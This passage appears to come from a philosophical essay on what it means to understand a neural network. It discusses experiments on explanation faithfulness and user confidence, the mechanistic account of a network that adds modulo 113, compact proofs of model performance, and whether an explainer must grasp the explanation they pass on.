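Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing the AI. They drew lines with random ups and downs and hid a peak or a valley in each one. Lines with a hidden peak belonged to class A, and lines with a hidden valley belonged to class B. Two hundred people had to predict which class an AI would choose for each line. A heat map marked where the hidden shape was but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so people had to work that out from 20 practice lines.

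The researchers made some of the maps less faithful by sliding the highlight sideways, so that it partly missed the peak or valley. Each person saw only one kind of map. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Overlap between the highlight and the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
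| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

So faithfulness matters, at least in this task. People with the two worst kinds of map did little better than guessing, but the difference between the two best kinds could be due to chance. Everyone was given a map, so we can't tell whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help.

Even among the 51 people with perfectly faithful maps, only 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many of the rest scored close to chance. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two had no answer.

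The eleven who predicted well without describing the right rule resemble the characters philosophers have imagined, who get the right answers without knowing why they are right. But they may have learned to spot a peak and described it badly, like the ballplayer who can't explain how he catches. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these possibilities with one question. The harder test from *Rules or Weights?* might help, because someone who had learned to spot peaks could presumably draw a line that the AI would put in class A, even if they would have called it "the jumpy kind".

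It was rarer for people to describe the right rule but predict badly. Of the 14 people with perfect maps who described the right rule, 12 also predicted well. This supports the knowledge account, because it suggests that people who know a rule can usually apply it. Among people whose maps were slightly off, nine of the 17 who described the right rule still got less than 80% of their predictions right. However, their maps sometimes pointed to the wrong part of the line, and the researchers could count a brief mention of "peaks" as a correct description. The rule was also very simple, and someone who knows a rule for combining a thousand features might not be able to apply it.

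### More confidence than accuracy

In the same experiment, 59% of the people with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of the people with the worst maps, whose predictions were about as accurate as chance. People's ratings of the explanations were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the maps were perfect.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a wider gap between confidence and accuracy when explanations were in words. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, yes-or-no questions such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Twenty-eight volunteers saw its answer and predicted how it would answer a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a *sports* car. They then made their predictions with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose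 from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the question a second time. But the volunteers ended up quite sure of predictions that were wrong more than a third of the time. When a follow-up question reversed an assumption in the original, they did worse than guessing both before the explanation (36% correct) and after it (40%).

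The volunteers' notes help explain this. They did well when the explanation contained a reason that also applied to the second question, such as a fact about free school lunches. But a persuasive detail sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand how a model behaves, but a gain of two points among 28 people is weak evidence for that. Language models making similar predictions gained much more from the explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Researchers use language models as stand-ins for people because they are cheaper, but in this study the models' yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*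 (2026) warns that such stand-ins can also bypass the explanations, which would make their scores a poor measure of how good the explanations are.

Other recent work also finds that explanations affect how people feel about an AI. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people trusted an AI more and rated their understanding of its behaviour more highly when they had explanations written by a language model. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate link between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. More trust is appropriate if the AI deserves it, but *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a review of earlier research, notes that explanations can affect people's opinions and performance in opposite ways.

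Some explanations do help people predict. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched a program move about and predicted its next action. Those who read an explanation from a language model predicted much better than those who read none, and not significantly better or worse than those who read one from a human expert. Participants didn't know beforehand what pattern the program might follow, so a sentence or two could tell them most of what they needed.

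*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of the field, reports that studies often disagree about whether explanations improve understanding, trust or performance, perhaps because they measure these things differently. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews experiments with heat maps and reports that results depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations. But much of this research measures how well people do a job with an AI's help, which they can do without understanding the AI, just as a driver can get home faster with a satnav without knowing why it chose the route.

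Recent evidence suggests that explanations help people predict a network's output when they reveal a simple rule that people can apply, and that they often make people more confident whether or not they reveal one. Reading somebody else's explanation doesn't expose the gaps in people's knowledge the way trying to explain how a zip works does.

### Predicting well from a false explanation

GPT-4's explanations of its own answers may not be faithful, since a language model can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with how it produced the answer. Hong and Roth accept this and ask whether such explanations can still help people. If they can, does a person who predicts a network's behavior well from an unfaithful explanation understand the network?

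Suppose the X-ray network relies entirely on the hospital's label, but its explanations always point to cloudy patches in the lungs. Nearly all of that hospital's patients have cloudy patches, and hardly anyone else does. A doctor who believes the explanations will predict the network's outputs very well. But if someone paints over the label on a cloudy X-ray, the doctor will predict "pneumonia" and the network will output "healthy".

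The doctor would therefore pass a test of forward simulation but fail a test of counterfactual simulation in which the label was painted over. Researchers are unlikely to think of that test if they believe the explanations too.

The doctor is like the sailor with his turning sphere of stars. On Hills's and Khalifa's accounts, neither of them understands why, because their beliefs about the cause are false. On the 2023 usability account, which doesn't require accuracy, the doctor could count as understanding the network if she only wants to predict its output. But she still doesn't understand why it produces that output. If a patient asked her why the network had labelled his X-ray "pneumonia", she would give the wrong answer with complete confidence.

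This verdict is harder to state because some researchers count helping people predict a network as one way of being faithful to it. By that definition, the doctor's explanations are quite faithful. It seems better to distinguish faithfulness from helping people predict, as Hong and Roth do when they point out that an explanation can improve people's predictions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

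### Simplified explanations

An explanation can help people understand a large network without being completely accurate. The only completely accurate account is the full list of the network's weights and how it combines them, which nobody can follow. If understanding required complete accuracy, people could never understand such a network.

LIME's simple model treats each word in a review as adding a fixed amount to the score. The network doesn't work that way, but the model may be close enough for reviews that are nearly the same. Scientists also use simplified models, such as the ideal gas model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, report that the philosopher Andrés Páez doubts that understanding why must be strictly true when it involves such idealisations. They add that philosophers who study idealisation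 disagree about what it is, but agree that its value doesn't depend only on accuracy.

Whether a simplified explanation gives understanding depends on what it leaves out. On Strevens's view, the forces missing from the ideal gas model make no difference to the approximate result, but LIME can leave out things that change the result. In one of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual tests, a review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the network classified it as positive. LIME set the baseline at 0.91 and gave each of five words a weight smaller than 0.04. Changing three of those words should therefore have had little effect, but it flipped the network's classification to negative.

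So the same method gave a helpful simplification of the review with the funny moment but a misleading one of this review. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model is inaccurate, such as at very high pressures, but someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when it will be. An explanation that points to the lungs when the network used the label names the wrong cause, so it isn't a simplification of what happened.

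### From the network to the world

People often want to understand a network because they hope to learn something new from it. A biologist whose network predicts a disease may ask for an explanation of the network to learn about the disease. In Greco's terms, the disease is the object of her understanding and the network is its vehicle.

Oh and Jin argue that she needs more than an accurate network and a faithful explanation. They set out the situation as a chain,

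*f* ← *h* ← *g*,

in which *f* is how the disease really works, *h* is the network, which approximates *f*, and *g* is the explanation, which approximates *h*. She can check that *h* is reliable by comparing its outputs with what happens to patients. She can check that *g* is faithful by comparing it with the network. But neither check compares the way the network works with the way the disease works.

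They give three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The first is real and closely resembles the hospital label. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected covid in chest X-rays. Faithful heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that show which side of the picture is left. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

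In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie a little differently for their X-rays. A network that detects the posture will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, in every hospital, so more testing of the same kind won't show which one the network detects. An X-ray of one sick patient lying like a healthy one would show this, but somebody has to know enough about the disease to arrange it.

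In the third case, the network has no misleading features and predicts perfectly. It could still reach its answers by steps that are nothing like how the disease works, just as two calculators can give the same sums with different circuits. A faithful explanation would then describe the network's steps correctly, but a biologist who took it for a description of the disease would be wrong.

Oh and Jin conclude that the chain can't show how something *actually* works. With support from elsewhere, it can suggest how it *possibly* works, which gives scientists a hypothesis to test. They connect this weaker result with work by Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz on understanding a subject. For Beisbart and Räz, the connections a person grasps within the subject may be mere probabilities, and a person can have some of this understanding without an explanation. Understanding *why* is more demanding, and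 on a strict reading of Räz and Beisbart it requires the real mechanism. Páez separates the two less sharply, since he treats understanding why as a local form of understanding a subject. So the biologist could understand her subject a little better from the network and still not understand why people get the disease.

Oh and Jin think that explanations made without looking inside a network are best suited to giving people a "functional" understanding of it, which means knowing what it is supposed to do but not how it does it. Many people know that a washing machine cleans clothes, for example, but not how it works.

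Emily Sullivan is more hopeful about what people can learn through networks, though she also thinks this requires evidence that the network is suitably linked to the world. As Oh and Jin describe her view, a network can be useful even if it works nothing like the thing it was trained on, provided scientists can translate facts about the network into claims about the world. For example, doctors know that pneumonia fills parts of the lungs with fluid, which shows up white on an X-ray. They therefore have good reason to connect a network's reliance on white patches with the disease, but no such reason if it relies on a marker in the corner. The heat maps for the two cases could be equally faithful, so doctors have to use what they know about lungs to judge which feature is connected with the disease.

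The argument about the third case also applies to ordinary science, so it proves less than it may seem to. Any set of observations fits more than one mechanism, and scientists narrow the choice by intervening, for example by giving a drug that blocks one step and watching what happens. A network that also predicted the results of such interventions would be much better evidence about the mechanism than one trained only on X-rays. Oh and Jin can answer that choosing the right intervention takes knowledge of the disease that the network doesn't supply. That seems correct, but it is a reason to use networks alongside other evidence, as biologists use microscopes.

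They also imagine a biologist whose network happens to work just as the disease does. She believes an explanation that is faithful to the network, so her beliefs about the disease are true. They say that she doesn't *know* they are true, because another network could have passed the same checks and misled her. Kvanvig would probably say that she still *understands* the disease, just as his lucky reader understands the history in the book, and Grimm would say that she doesn't. Either way, she has no good reason to expect her next network to be right.

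## What taking a network apart shows

Heat maps and LIME relate a network's inputs to its outputs but leave out the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those steps. They have found only fragments in large networks, but they have a nearly complete account of one very small network. That network is therefore a good case for asking what a person gains from such an account.

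In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. If the total reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

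### Adding with angles

The network turns each number into an angle rather than adding and subtracting the way a person would. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, where 2π is a full turn. Counting from 0 to 113 takes you round a circle *k* times and back to where you started. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.

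To add two numbers, it adds their angles. If we write *w* for 2π*k*/113, the network combines the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score by turning back through *c*'s angle and taking the cosine of what is left. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results:

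score of *c* = the sum, over the frequencies *k*, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

In the earlier example, 50 + 80, if *c* is 17, then *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so the angle is exactly *k* full turns and the cosine is 1 for every *k*. If *c* is 18, then *a* + *b* − *c* is 112. At *k* = 1 that is almost a full turn, and the cosine is about 0.998. A network that used only this frequency would have to distinguish 1 from 0.998, and a tiny error could make it output 18.

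At *k* = 40 the score for 18 drops to about −0.61, so 17 and 18 are easy to tell apart. But *k* = 40 isn't enough by itself either, because the answer 65 scores 0.998 there. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 17 a total of 2, compared with about 0.39 for 18 and about 0.11 for 65.

The real network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here is what they give for 50 + 80 if each counts equally (in the network some count for more than others):

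| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

After 17, the numbers with the highest scores are 33 and 1, which tie at about half of 17's score. 18 scores lower than both.

### Having all the answers

Suppose one person has followed all this, and another has a table of the 12,769 answers. Both can predict the network's output for any sum. Anyone who can add could do almost as well, even if they have never heard of neural networks, because the network is almost always right. All three would get nearly full marks on a forward simulation test.

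They differ when somebody asks about changes to the network. The person who follows the algorithm can see from the last column that deleting frequency 52 would bring 33 closer to 17, with a score of about 3.2 against 4, but that 17 would still win. She can also work out that on a clock with 114 hours, frequency 38 would give the same score to answers 3 hours apart, since 38 × 3 = 114. With 113 hours no frequency has this problem, because 113 is prime.

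The table doesn't help with either question. Someone could make another table for each possible deletion, much as Block's programmers could always add more conversations to their machine, but every new kind of question would need a new set of tables.

But a complete explanation doesn't guarantee that its reader will understand. Someone who has forgotten what a cosine is could learn by rote that the network sums cosines at five frequencies and still have no idea why 17 beats 18. She would be in the same position as Ruth, who could recite why the block slides. Opening up the network gives researchers a better explanation, but still leaves open what it takes to grasp one.

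### Testing the account

An explanation this neat warrants a little suspicion, since a researcher looking for circles might find them anywhere. Nanda and colleagues checked it in several ways.

The researchers looked for other frequencies. Of the 56 possible, only six had a noticeable size in the part of the network that turns numbers into coordinates, and later parts made real use of only five. The researchers also compared the formula with the network's scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores.

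The best evidence came from removing parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's errors much larger, while deleting every frequency except those five made them slightly smaller. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything that carried the five cosines and sines from the last layer of units, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal chances.

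The network also contains something the account leaves out, and it performed slightly better when the researchers deleted it. The account is therefore a simplification, like the ideal gas model, but the researchers had tested the effect of what it omits.

The account also helped explain how the network learned. Early in training, the network got all the sums it had seen right and most of the others wrong. After thousands of rounds like this, it rather suddenly learned to do the others, a change researchers call "grokking". Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how well it would have done at each stage of training using only those frequencies.

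Nanda and colleagues found three phases. For about 1,400 rounds the network memorised examples. From then until about round 9,400 it built up the algorithm that uses angles, though its results on new sums hardly changed. After that it lost what it had memorised, and its results on new sums finally rose sharply. The sudden change in performance came at the end of a gradual change inside the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this as evidence that taking networks apart can show how they learn as well as how they work. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

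### What the account left out

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on this work, describes the network as performing "a completely understandable algorithm". *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how such networks do modular addition "remains challenging", especially in theory.

Both views can be right. Anyone with school trigonometry can understand the algorithm, but it requires multiplying cosines, and the units in this part of the network can't multiply. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Nanda and colleagues found that the outputs of 433 of the 512 units closely match formulas containing the right products. This describes the outputs but doesn't explain how adding and cutting off at zero can produce them.

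Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and others proposed an answer for a closely related kind of network. In their account, the units together estimate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. A person could follow every step of the earlier account without noticing that it lacked this explanation, much as people can rate their understanding of a zip highly until they have to explain how the wedge works.

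### Different mechanisms for the same behaviour

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and others found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to do the same sums with what they called the "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock". In the pizza algorithm, the network places the two numbers as points on the circle and takes the midpoint of the line between them. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from which line the midpoint is on. But if the points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, so that frequency isn't much help and the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair.

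Pizza networks and clock networks both learn to answer correctly, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart by their answers but could by their scores, because only a pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. This is a good reason to look inside networks, and it doesn't undermine the idea that each has a mechanism people can understand.

It's more worrying when researchers look inside the same network and disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case that Wilson Wu and others had pointed out. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the account of modular addition to a wider class of operations, such as shuffling a few objects and then shuffling them again. A team led by Dashiell Stander then analysed the same task and reached a different explanation. Both explanations looked valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent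 with each other.

Two contradictory explanations can't both be completely true, but each may be partly true. Wu's team, which included Jaburi, took this view and offered a fuller account intended to reconcile the two.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and others trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough for a computer to search through all the candidate explanations. Many different sets of parts in a single network could reproduce its behaviour, and often several different series of logical steps fitted the same set of parts. All of these explanations passed the tests that researchers commonly use. Nobody can search a bigger network this way, so a researcher who finds one explanation that passes may not know how many others would too.

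Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers are wrong to assume that each network has one true breakdown into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without insisting that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, researchers who break a network's activity into features get more or fewer depending on their settings. Williams and colleagues suggest this needn't mean the method has failed, since a coarse set of features might suit one purpose and a fine set another.

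This seems right about levels of detail. You can explain a car's movement by its engine or by the burning of petrol in the cylinders, and the two explanations are compatible. But it doesn't help us choose between the clock and the pizza. A given network either uses the midpoint or it doesn't, and a researcher who chose the wrong answer because it suited her purposes would wrongly predict what happens to the scores when the numbers are far apart.

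### Understanding as a short proof

To choose between rival explanations, researchers need to measure how much each one explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an explanation of a network to prove that the network works. The better you understand the network, the shorter the proof should be. The AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents this as a way to test whether interpretability is working.

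"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small networks that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four, and you can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every one. That proof is sound, but it is just a very large table, so writing it takes no understanding of how the network works.

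The researchers took the networks apart and found that each does roughly two things. It first gives every number in the list a weight, which grows about 3.4 times for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39 and more than 200,000 times as much as 30. It then copies whatever has the most weight to its output.

This gives you some shortcuts. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference to the network, so the proof doesn't need to consider every order separately. And Gross and colleagues could prove that if one of these networks correctly handles the simpler lists made from a list's numbers, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also handle the full list. They had a computer carry out 102 different kinds of proof on every network. These four show what happened, with averages over all 151:

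| How the proof works | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Run it on the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism to avoid even that | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the networks made the proofs much shorter. But the shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy, even though the networks were right 99.9% of the time.

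The guarantees got worse because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out. If you estimate a supermarket bill by rounding each of a hundred prices to the nearest pound, you'll usually be within a few pounds of the total, because the errors mostly cancel. But you can only prove that you're within fifty pounds. The possible errors in a simplified description of a network can add up in the same way, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

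ARC, a research group that funded the work on proofs, describes a related project in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It wants to verify that networks will behave safely, using explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language. Gross and colleagues think one way forward may be to ask what errors typically do instead of what they could do in the worst case. This assurance would be weaker, but more like what physicists have about a gas, since they cannot rule out that all the air in a room will rush into one corner.

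Measuring understanding by proof length correctly ranks the person with the table lowest, although she can predict every answer. The measure also favors accurate descriptions of a network. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that were closer to the simplified description.

But it also rewards cleverness at proofs. One trick in the table doubles the guarantee without changing the length of the proof or the number of things about the network that the proof leaves unexplained. The trick does use some understanding, because it works only because Gross and colleagues had learned which parts of the network barely vary. But someone else might have known the same facts and not thought of the trick.

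Another limitation is that a proof can be short without anyone following it. A computer did the 2 million steps, and somebody who trusts the result knows only that the network is at least 70% accurate. This is like knowing that Lean has accepted a theorem. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no really new insights into the networks. (Yip's work on the units that estimate an integral did, and it came from the same search for shorter proofs.)

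The method has also helped compare explanations. When Wu and others tested the rival explanations of the shuffling networks, neither of the earlier ones gave a useful guarantee, but the combined one did for many networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think proofs of this kind are among the most promising methods in the field because they reward several good qualities in an explanation at once.

### Two standards for understanding a network

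*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Such goals include controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

This is an ability account that also requires knowledge. The doctor who believes the false explanation of the X-ray network doesn't meet that requirement, however well she predicts, because she has no knowledge of the mechanism. The person with the table of sums doesn't meet it either.

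The definition's weak point is the word "or". Suppose an engineer discovers that switching off a particular unit stops a chatbot from swearing. He knows something about the mechanism and has used it to achieve a practical goal, so he seems to satisfy the definition. But he may have no idea why the unit has this effect, or what else it does. We'd normally say he knows how to stop the swearing, not that he understands how the chatbot decides what to write.

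Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from explanation instead. They hold, citing Strevens and Khalifa, that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They then give four conditions that a mechanistic explanation has to meet:

- It is about the network itself and not the larger system around it, such as a chatbot's web search.
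- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces causes step by step without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match what the network computes at each layer. If you explained a pizza network with the clock algorithm, your explanation would be only behaviourally faithful, because it would reach the right answers by the wrong steps.

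Ayonrinde and Jaburi's other paper lists the qualities that make one explanation better than another, and gives formulas for them. One is "co-explanation", which means how much better an explanation *E* predicts all the observations together than it predicts them one at a time:

log [ P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ given *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ given *E*) × P(*x*₂ given *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ given *E*) ) ].

If the observations are the network's answers, the algorithm with angles scores the same on this as the table, even though the algorithm ties all the answers together. Both predict every answer with certainty, so all the probabilities are 1 and their logarithms are 0.

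Simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation either. The algorithm is much shorter than a list of 12,769 answers, but "add the numbers and subtract 113 if you need to" is shorter still, and it has nothing to do with how the network works. The requirement to trace causes inside the network rules it out. So in this example the four conditions mostly determine which explanation is right, and the formulas help only after those conditions have excluded the table and the rule of arithmetic.

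The two standards mostly cover different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what the explanation must be like but leave open what it takes to grasp it, while Sharkey and colleagues describe what a person must be able to do but are less specific about what the person must know. A combined standard could require someone to have a faithful explanation and be able to use it to predict what will happen when parts of the network change. The person who could say what deleting frequency 52 would do meets this standard, but the engineer with the swearing chatbot doesn't.

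### Whether people could understand a large network

A network that adds modulo 113 is not much like a large language model. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger networks use more and bigger mechanisms for much harder tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that an exact analysis would be difficult even for other operations in clock arithmetic, since not all of them have a neat formula like the one for addition.

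People might fail to understand a large network because it uses ideas they can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts", meaning ideas that nobody could translate into human terms, rather than ideas that people haven't had yet but that a good teacher might be able to explain. If a network depends heavily on alien concepts, they think mechanistic interpretability may be hopeless. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that people could understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, given enough time and suitable aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field depends on this being true, but offer no argument for it.

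The adding network gives the optimists some support. Sharkey and colleagues use it as an example of how differently networks and people solve problems, because researchers understood its method only in retrospect. Yet a good sixth-former can follow the method. However, mathematicians have been rewriting problems in terms of sines and cosines for two hundred years, and Nanda knew what to look for. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had invented, researchers might have seen only numbers they couldn't interpret.

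The number of mechanisms in a network may be a bigger obstacle to understanding it than their strangeness. Suppose a language model contains a million of them, and each is as easy to follow as adding with angles. People could understand any one of them but never see how they work together to produce a particular sentence. It would be like the proof of the four-colour theorem, where a mathematician can check any cluster on the list but can't find a reason that covers them all.

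Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, meaning that it tries to understand a complex system through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at every level. Physiologists can explain how the heart pumps blood without following every molecule in it, and researchers might find mechanisms in a language model that are large enough to explain a whole ability. Williams and colleagues are right that studying mechanisms doesn't require starting with single units, but researchers still have to find out whether large networks have understandable mechanisms at a higher level.

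In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that researchers who take networks apart have discovered many striking mechanisms in large models, but that their field is still largely qualitative and depends on people's judgment of what a result means. Researchers often assume, for example, that a network's features correspond to directions in the space of its internal activity, and that each feature is active on only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory of how networks learn will show when such assumptions are true.

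The mechanisms researchers publish are also likely to be the ones that made sense to them, so you can't estimate from a collection of well-understood mechanisms in large networks what proportion of the rest anyone could understand.

### Judging the work by its usefulness

Because of these doubts, some researchers have started to ask whether this work is useful. Much of the discussion concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can label. Researchers now test whether these features help with practical jobs, such as making a network forget something or detecting a property of its input, as well as whether the labels look sensible. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler detector was better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. That December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*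 that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge its work by progress on practical problems.

This is a big change for the researcher who took apart the adding network, but there are good reasons for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which a plausible explanation turned out to be incomplete or unrelated to what was happening inside the network. Researchers are as likely as anyone to mistake the feeling of understanding for understanding. If an explanation is supposed to help you remove a network's bias and the bias remains, you know something is wrong.

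Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that fully understanding networks is still worth attempting, partly because it helps when you can't tell from a network's behaviour which of two explanations is true. You can't tell with the X-ray network as long as the hospital's label and the cloudy patches always occur together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position in between. They accept that how detailed an explanation should be depends on its purpose, so someone who needs a safety guarantee may need a more precise explanation than someone who just wants to nudge the network's outputs. But they treat usefulness on a practical task as one of several signs of a good explanation. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. That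 is sensible advice, but it can't define understanding, because causal understanding is one of its criteria.

The adding network is a problem for defining understanding by practical success. Knowing how it works has little practical use, since nobody needs a neural network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Yet few people understand any other network nearly as well. Sharkey and colleagues can still count this as understanding, because their definition also counts prediction. But the network's answers are easy to predict without any explanation, so the predictions that matter are about what happens when someone interferes with it.

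Whether a practical test reveals understanding depends on the task a researcher chooses. A false explanation of the X-ray network may be as useful as the correct one for sorting next month's films from the same hospital, but only the correct one will help her adapt the network for a hospital that doesn't print labels.

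## Whether the explainer must grasp why the explanation holds

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher called Stella, who believes that God created humans in their present form. Stella thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues that the children come to know this from Stella, even though she doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

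Stella may still have a good grasp of the theory. She might be able to explain how small inherited differences add up over many generations, and answer the children's questions about it. A supply teacher could have the opposite problem. Suppose he reads aloud a textbook proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², in which the numbers form L-shaped layers of a square. He believes every word but has no idea what the layers have to do with the sum. A pupil who draws the square as he reads may see exactly why the result holds.

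These cases raise three questions. Must someone who explains a result see how it follows? Must they also be able to explain the facts they use to explain it? Does the listener's understanding depend on either? The case of the supply teacher suggests that a listener can understand a result even if the person explaining it doesn't. The pupil understands the theorem whether the teacher explained it or only passed on the textbook author's explanation.

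Some philosophers doubt that telling can pass on understanding. Linda Zagzebski thinks a teacher can at best set up the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Hills similarly holds that a speaker can't hand over the abilities that make up cognitive control. Kenneth Boyd replies that telling is enough in easy cases. If a friend tells you that the road is closed because a tree fell across it, you understand at once. Federica Malfatti argues that a speaker can deliberately produce understanding that she herself lacks, if a theory or some other representation carries the content from her to the listener. In the supply teacher's case, the textbook carries the content.

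Zagzebski and Malfatti disagree less than they seem to. If understanding doesn't pass from speaker to listener, and the listener has to produce her own, it's hard to see why the speaker must have any. Boyd's example fits this too, because you already know how fallen trees affect traffic.

A teacher who grasps the proof is still better than a supply teacher who only reads it out from a book. The supply teacher can't answer a pupil who asks what happens if you start from 3 instead of 1, and he will repeat any misprint in the book.

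### What Newton couldn't explain

Newton explained why planets further from the Sun take longer to go round it. Suppose a planet of mass *m* moves in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v*. Keeping it on the circle takes a force of *mv*²/*r*, and the Sun's gravity supplies a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *M* is the mass of the Sun and *G* is a constant. If one orbit takes a time *T*, the speed is 2π*r*/*T*. Setting the two forces equal then gives

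*T*² = 4π²*r*³ / *GM*.

So the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, which is one of Kepler's laws. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should be about 1.87 Earth years, which matches its measured length.

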